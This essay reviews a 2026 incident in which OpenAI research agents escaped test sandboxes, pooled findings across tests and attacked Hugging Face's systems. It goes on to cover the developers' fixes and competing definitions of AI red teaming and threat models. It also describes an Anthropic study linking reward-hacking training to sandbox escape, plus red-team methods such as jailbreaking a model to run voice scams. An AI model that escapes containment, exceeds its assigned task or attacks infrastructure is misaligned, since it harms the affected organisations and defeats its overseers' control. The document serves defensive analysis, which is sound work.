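OpenAI's report can also support the opposite conclusion. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an "automated agent collective" acting offensively without authorisation. From this, it concludes that organisations can no longer assume that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction or are limited by how much a few people can coordinate. Agents in separate tests shared what they had found and combined weaknesses that might have looked minor individually. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July. Someone inspecting one sandbox at a time could easily have missed it.

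As Khlaaf says, OpenAI has an interest in this reading, because losing to a new kind of opponent is less embarrassing than leaving a system unsecured. But METR also found that the agents were quite organised. One agent handed out roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. METR also reports that agents joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their assigned task, so misunderstanding the rules can't fully explain what they did.

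The models need not have meant any harm. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write that company's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Justin Cappos's explanation in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* is that models pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless they are trained not to. A security team needs to determine intent only if the answer would change its defences, and for a sandbox it wouldn't.

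The claim that nobody had foreseen such an actor is much weaker. AI safety researchers had warned about such incidents for years, and people had often dismissed the warnings as hypothetical (Fortune, 2026). On 1 July, the OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj told a conference that models might try to help "in an overzealous fashion" and take control of the machine they were running on. In an interview published days before the breach, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, described models trying to escape their test environments (Axios, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). Sinha and colleagues, however, had written in 2025 that misaligned systems appeared to pose very little risk at the time.

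So the methods for containing the agents existed, as did the warning that they might be needed, and OpenAI had built strong sandboxes with that danger in mind. But it hadn't planned for hundreds of skilled, cooperating programs to attack the shared service. OpenAI had given many tests the same password for that service, which would have looked reckless under a threat model that listed such programs as adversaries. The two readings are therefore compatible. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts both in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, where he blames "a colossal failure of supervision and procedure" as well as the misalignment.

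OpenAI draws a similar conclusion in its lessons for security. It says groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as before. But it wants several independent layers of each, since an agent may find the one mistake in an otherwise well-configured system.

Isolation helps much less once a product is on sale, because customers buy agents to read mail, spend money and change files, which a fully isolated agent can't do. The developer therefore also has to make the model less inclined to misbehave. OpenAI reports that adding the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI designed the test after the incident.

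To test whether faulty training can cause such behaviour, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 tasks from its own collection that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model showed a tendency to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. The same model without the extra training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. Another language model simulated all the results of the tested model's actions, so no real system was at risk, but the setting was artificial. The experiment still gives developers a reason to repair their training tasks, since firewalls don't fix those.

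### What the developers changed

OpenAI stopped all work with the research model on 25 July. Anthropic paused its hacking tests, and for several weeks also paused the riskier parts of its training for unreleased models. By the end of August both companies had described longer-term changes, many of them unfinished:

| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Stronger sandboxes for risky work, with two separate layers of network controls | Stronger sandboxes for risky internal tests; no internet access by default in outside partners' hacking tests |
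| Monitoring | Programs that read models' reasoning and actions and alert staff, ideally within 30 minutes | A program that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Attacks on its own defences | Regular automated attacks on its research systems by its own models | Models try to escape from the sandbox before a test begins, under close supervision |
| Training | More rewards for staying within bounds, and set points at which staff must intervene | Closer review of training tasks that models can cheat on |

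Most of these are established security measures, although having the suspected model play the attacker is unusual. The changes to training have no close equivalent in older security practice.

Anthropic also asks its partners to check that every task can be solved, because agents often try other approaches when the intended one doesn't work. Prompts should now include the instruction "You should not access the internet" instead of the statement "You do not have internet access". When that statement turned out to be false, Claude had a reason to think that real websites were part of the exercise.

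OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but it is easier to recognise an attack after studying it for a month. Monitoring also depends on people acting on what it finds. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Anthropic had a similar weakness in its training, where automated monitors flagged some faulty tasks and human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

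## Attempts at shared definitions and joint practice

OpenAI and Anthropic borrowed heavily from security practice after the incidents of summer 2026, but the AI safety and security fields still don't agree on what "red teaming" and "threat model" mean. Several groups have proposed shared definitions since early 2024. Their proposals range from splitting AI red teaming into separately named kinds of test to merging it with the security profession's own red teams.

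### Dividing the term

In December 2023 NIST asked for public comments on the testing guidelines that the executive order had told it to write. One reply came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a non-profit that works on risks from the most advanced AI systems. Writing for the institute, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024), in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, complained that AI practitioners used "red-teaming" for many distinct techniques. They asked NIST to define and distinguish these, and suggested four kinds:

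- In-house stress testing, in which a developer's own experts look for unwanted behaviour. Microsoft tested GPT-4 and its Bing chatbot this way, first with 20 specialists exploring freely and then with more than 50 in weekly sessions.
- Third-party stress testing, in which outside experts do the same work. OpenAI's GPT-4 testers each spent 10 to 40 hours on it, for about $100 an hour.
- Capture-the-flag events, in which a large crowd looks for flaws, as at DEF CON in 2023.
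- Adversary simulation, in which skilled people pursue a malicious goal with the resources and persistence of a real attacker.

Ee and colleagues consider adversary simulation the closest to what security people traditionally mean by red teaming. They cite Khlaaf when they compare in-house testing to boundary testing, so an AI safety organisation had accepted much of her complaint within a year. But they keep "red-teaming" as the general name for all four practices.

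The categories overlap. In-house and third-party stress testing differ mainly in who employs the testers, and an outside firm could also carry out an adversary simulation. Labels would be more informative if they named both the tester and the method.

As an example of adversary simulation, Ee and colleagues describe an exercise by RAND, a research organisation. Fourteen groups of three researchers each planned a biological attack, and eight specialists in security and biology assessed the plans. Some groups had the internet and one of two language models, while others had only the internet and served as a control. Ee and colleagues recommend including a control because it shows how much danger already exists. With fewer than five groups per condition on average, the exercise could reliably detect only a large effect. It also had no defenders trying to catch the planners, and would fail Khlaaf's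 condition.

Such exercises are expensive. Ee and colleagues would use them for risks to national security but are unsure whether they are worth the cost for smaller or unintended harms.

They also asked NIST for guidance on threat modeling, which they define as outlining a "structured causal story" of how an AI system could lead to catastrophic harm. This is the safety sense of the term, but they also require a threat model to trace each risk to specific capabilities, actors and vulnerabilities, which brings it closer to the security sense. With those details, testers can check the story against a real system. The definition would still exclude the theft of a company's customer list, because that isn't a catastrophe.

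Ee and colleagues accuse security people of using the term "defence in depth" loosely. It means protecting something with several layers of defence. In nuclear engineering, the layers must be independent so that one event can't defeat them all, but people in cybersecurity often use the term for any overlapping layers. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, a single tsunami knocked out the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries.

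In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order containing the instruction that had prompted NIST's request. The idea of dividing the term remained in other proposals.

Majumdar and colleagues distinguish "micro-level" red teaming, which examines a model, from "macro-level" red teaming, which follows the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. For a company that wants an email assistant, a micro-level team would test how the model handles a hidden instruction. A macro-level team would start by asking whether the company needs AI for this task, and during design it would question the assistant's permission to send mail. Once the assistant was in use, the team would check whether staff had learned to ignore real alarms because false ones were so frequent. When the company retired the assistant, the team would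 look for copies of private mail left in backups.

This approach could catch the assistant's most dangerous permission before anyone built anything. But its definition of red teaming is very wide. A team that reviews the business case, the data, the law and the backups does much of what a company's risk managers do. The goals of micro-level red teaming include finding a model's limits and generating edge cases, which Khlaaf wanted developers to call boundary testing. Majumdar and colleagues therefore keep the disputed name for the activity she wanted to rename, and extend it to many others.

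Majumdar and colleagues also want threat models to cover groups of AI agents, because agents that coordinate may create weaknesses that no single component has. A year later, OpenAI's agents pooled what they had learned in supposedly separate tests. The agents themselves were the adversary in that case, whereas Majumdar and colleagues had mainly imagined an outside adversary exploiting such a group.

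### Fitting AI tests into older practice

CISA saw no need for a separate discipline for AI red teaming. In an article dated 26 November 2024, the agency defines AI red teaming as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". It places this within the testing, evaluation, verification and validation of AI, which it treats as part of the same process for software in general (Baksh, 2024, *CISA urges use of traditional software evaluation framework for ‘red-teaming’ AI*).

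CISA argues that three supposedly new features of AI are familiar from ordinary software. Ordinary software can kill, as in 1986, when errors in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine led to several deaths. It has to cope with unexpected situations, such as a pedestrian stepping in front of a car with automatic brakes. It can also be unpredictable. The Therac-25's error appeared only when operations finished in the wrong order, and in 2021, changing a byte or so of the input to the NGINX web server could give an attacker control of the machine.

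The comparisons about safety and unexpected situations are convincing. But CISA goes too far when it calls all software "fundamentally probabilistic" and cites Rice's theorem in support. Under that theorem, no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a given way. That doesn't make any particular program random, and engineers can and do prove things about individual programs. CISA concedes that existing methods need some adapting for AI, but thinks none of the differences justifies a drastically different approach.

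In software testing, verification means checking whether a product meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it suits its intended use. To do either for a general-purpose model, testers would first need a specification, something like the detailed model cards that Cattell wants.

The term "third-party" in CISA's definition excludes a developer's own red team, including most of the people at Microsoft and OpenAI who do this work. But the definition doesn't mention an adversary, so an outside audit of a hiring program for bias would count as red teaming.

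Sinha and colleagues want to merge security and AI red teams. Either kind of team would take on specialists from the other field, and the merged teams would test whole systems. They expect this to work because security red teams have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and everyday devices with network connections. As an example of what poor coordination can lead to, they cite a flaw that let researchers extract training data from ChatGPT. Google released models with the same flaw after OpenAI had fixed it.

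Sinha and colleagues respond to the objection that AI and software differ in kind. They argue that attackers exploit both, and that components that are secure separately may be insecure together. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this argument, since the agents combined weaknesses that might each have looked minor.

However, the answer covers only attacks and doesn't explain why specialists in break-ins should run a study of how a chatbot talks to suicidal users. Sinha and colleagues propose that the team consult psychologists. That could work well for a single test, but the security specialists might still decide which tests to run. Majumdar and colleagues, who also want AI red teams to learn from cybersecurity, warn that its methods may not work for systems that behave probabilistically and depend so much on their social setting.

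Sinha and colleagues argue for the merger but don't test it. A company could test it by giving the same product to a security team, an AI team and a mixed team for the same number of hours, and comparing the serious problems each found.

### Microsoft's common description

Microsoft's AI red team took a more practical approach and standardised how it describes its findings. The company set up the team in 2018, at first mainly to look for traditional security weaknesses and for ways to fool machine learning models. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products, according to Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. The team describes each problem under the same headings, which it calls an ontology. One of its cases, an application that uses generative AI to process video, shows what goes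 under each:

1. The system is the model or application under test, here the whole video application.
2. The actor is the person the testers imitate, here a hostile user.
3. The tactics, techniques and procedures are the stages of the attack, the methods used at each stage and the exact steps for repeating it. The testers scanned the services that the application used, uploaded a malicious video file, and watched the replies for details of internal resources.
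4. The weakness is whatever made the attack possible. The application used an old version of FFmpeg, a video-processing program, which let an outsider make the server send requests on their behalf.
5. The impact is the harm that could follow. An attacker could have reached internal resources and gained privileges that nobody had authorised.

The people responsible for the application updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without access to the network's resources. The testers had scanned the target and broken in through ordinary software, without needing to trick a language model. None of the AI papers in the Carnegie Mellon review reported either stage.

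The actor may also be someone who means no harm. In one operation, testers talked to a chatbot while posing as a person in distress, such as someone who had lost a loved one or intended to harm themselves. In another, they asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying either person's gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and recorded by hand the apparent gender of each person in the images.

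Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user gets it by accident than when someone obtains it with a jailbreak. This is a good reason to test for accidents, which researchers often overlook because they assume a hostile user. But it doesn't address Cattell's objection that red teaming needs an adversary. Microsoft drops that requirement, although their paper describes AI red teaming as "emulating real-world attacks against end-to-end systems".

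The headings fit attacks better than accidents. The entry for the distressed user lists "Defense Evasion" as a tactic, though a grieving person talking to a chatbot isn't trying to evade defenses.

Microsoft calls this a threat model ontology, and it contains much of a security threat model, including an attacker, a route and a weakness. It has no separate heading for trust boundaries or for whether the defenders noticed the attack, so a completed entry is closer to a well-organised report of a finding than to a review of a design. But Bullwinkel and colleagues also use the headings for planning, and recommend choosing an impact that matters and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it.

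One of the paper's eight lessons is that AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking. Benchmarks make models easy to compare but can only measure harms that somebody has already defined, whereas red teamers can look for new ones. Microsoft's team, for example, wondered whether a more persuasive model could run scams by itself. The testers jailbroke a model, gave it advice on persuasion and connected it to speech recognition and an artificial voice so it could speak with a victim. This proof of concept showed that someone could build such a system, but it did not measure how many people the system would fool.

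At Microsoft, partner teams run the benchmarks, and the red team's discoveries can become new benchmarks. Cattell similarly distinguishes red teaming from evaluations, and the distinction doesn't depend on there being an attacker or a defender. By this standard, a run of 10,000 stock prompts is a benchmark, whatever the developer calls it.

### Catalogues and tools

Many products sold or shared as red teaming tools blur the line between red teaming and benchmarking. CSET examined 23 red teaming resources and evaluation tools, of which 18 could test a model directly. Some work like benchmarks, including NVIDIA's garak, which runs ready-made tests centred on prompt injection. Others, such as Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, provide a framework for building tests, but testers have to supply their own data and some of their own code. A team without programmers may therefore end up using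 the toolmaker's threat model.

More than half of the tools used a language model to judge the answers, and CSET found none with explicit support for human judges. It also found nothing in the documentation about how reliable the automatic scores were. Human judges often disagree too, but a developer can measure and report that disagreement, as Anthropic did in 2022.

CSET defines a threat model as a description of an AI system, its relevant vulnerabilities and the contexts in which they might arise, including how people interact with it. Like Microsoft, CSET includes ordinary users. Its examples also list the system's privileges and possible defences, so they are closer to a security team's threat model than Microsoft's headings are.

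MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems, provides a shared vocabulary for attacks and complements MITRE's older ATT&CK. Microsoft's team labels its attacks with entries from both whenever it can. In September 2025, ATLAS contained 66 techniques, 46 more specific sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). MITRE also began to record how much evidence shows that each technique works. For example, it calls a technique "feasible" if researchers have shown that it works in a research or academic setting. Companies can now give priority to techniques with better evidence, which partly addresses the complaint that AI researchers study attacks no criminal would bother with.

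*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike and several banks, helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies in the catalogue. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month. The project also produced early guidance and code for imitating attacks, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. MITRE plans to connect the code to Caldera, its tool for imitating attackers.

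NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that classifies them by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, among other things. OWASP's guide to red teaming generative AI focuses more on how to run a test. Neither ATLAS nor NIST's taxonomy settles what red teaming is, but a tester can use them to say precisely which attacks a product faced. They are less useful when there is no attacker. ATLAS catalogues adversaries' methods, so it isn't designed for failures such as a chatbot inventing a law when a lawyer asks it a question in good faith.

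### Standards and law

An international definition of AI red teaming is being developed, but slowly. In April 2025 ISO/IEC, the partnership of two international standards organisations, registered a project for a technical specification on AI red teaming, numbered 42119-7. The specification is to cover all types of AI system and contain definitions, methods for planning and carrying out tests, and procedures for reporting the results. DIN, Germany's standards body, still listed it as a project in August 2026 (*ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*).

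The specification will probably resemble CISA's approach. Its methods are to follow ISO/IEC's existing software testing standards where appropriate, and a related document, ISO/IEC (2025), already explains how to apply those standards to AI. The working group brings together ISO/IEC's committees on AI and software engineering, but not its separate committee on information security.

Red teaming also appears in the planned Part 8 of the series, on generative systems that take and produce text. ISO/IEC treats it there as one method of assessing quality, which in this document includes safety. SmartCitiesWorld, reporting on Singapore's proposal for Part 8, described red teaming with the phrase "ethical hackers simulate cyberattacks". This older meaning covers only part of what a tester would do to assess the quality and safety of a chatbot's answers. The article is a small example of the misunderstanding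 Khlaaf predicted, although it doesn't seem to have led anyone to buy or trust a product.

The EU's AI Act uses a different term, requiring "adversarial testing" of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. *Why Generative AI Requires a New Security Testing Strategy*, a sponsored column in The Cipher Brief, mentions this requirement alongside the American executive order, which it says referred to red teaming a dozen times. "Adversarial testing" is a better name for most jailbreak and prompt injection tests because it implies an opponent without suggesting that anyone tested the company's defenders, but it is a poor description of Microsoft's conversations with a distressed user.

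In late 2025, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute also published a standard specifically for security, which sets baseline requirements for AI models and systems. HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (2026) describes it as a strong signal that security testing and vulnerability management are important. HackerOne runs bug bounties for other companies, so it would benefit if more of them agreed.

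### The definitions compared

| Proposal | Red teaming | Threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Ee and colleagues | Several kinds of test, of which adversary simulation is closest to the security meaning | A causal story of how an AI system leads to catastrophe, traced to capabilities, actors and vulnerabilities |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Critical examination of a model, and of a whole system from inception to retirement | A map of attack routes across technical, social and emergent behaviour |
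| CISA | Safety and security evaluation by a third party, as part of software testing | Not defined in its article |
| Sinha and colleagues | Simulated attacks that help defenders protect their systems | An explicit account of particular attackers' goals, resources and methods |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Imitating real attacks on whole systems, and also ordinary users who run into failures | System, actor, methods, weakness and impact |
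| CSET | An evaluation method for discovering flaws and vulnerabilities | The system, its vulnerabilities and the contexts in which they arise, including human interactions |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Definition in preparation | No definition published |
| EU AI Act | "Adversarial testing" in place of red teaming | Not part of the testing requirement |

Only Sinha and colleagues include helping the defenders in their definition of red teaming. CISA and CSET don't require an adversary, and Microsoft requires one only sometimes. Most of these groups have therefore kept the broad AI usage and tried to clarify what it includes. The definitions of a threat model have more in common, since most cover who is involved and which weakness leads to the harm.

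### Whether practice has changed

Some AI companies now describe attackers in the security profession's terms. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity, and matched the users' actions to techniques in ATT&CK. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how they orchestrate their work rather than by technical skill. The sample includes only users Anthropic caught, who may differ from those it missed. Even so, red teams now have some evidence to use when imitating people who misuse models for hacking.

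In February 2026, researchers at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense also used the shared catalogue, ATLAS, to analyse attacks involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act without continuous human oversight. They looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on, since a defence against one of those might stop several attacks (CTID, 2026). By late 2024, CISA was including AI systems in its red team assessments and had started to receive requests for penetration tests of language models.

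Some tests have become more specific, as the threat models for GPT-Red and the 2026 prompt injection competition show. These examples come from well-funded organisations that chose to publish, so they don't show what a typical company does.

Other evidence suggests habits have changed less. CSET still found that red teaming practices "vary widely", with few established standards. In April 2026 the technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) placed ATLAS in the "Assess" category of its guide to new technology, meaning it is worth examining but not yet generally recommended. Thoughtworks added that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

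The names have hardly changed. OpenAI still uses "red teaming" for both manual probing and an automated search for jailbreaks in its account of GPT-5.6, three years after saying it was working towards clearer terms. Ee and colleagues mention "boundary testing" only as a comparison, and none of the later proposals in the table uses it as the general name.

There is also little sign that developers routinely test their own defenders. The two more specific examples, GPT-Red and the prompt injection competition, tested models rather than defenders. OpenAI plans to have its models regularly attack its own research systems. This could come much closer to red teaming in Khlaaf's sense if the company also records whether its staff respond within the 30 minutes it now allows them.
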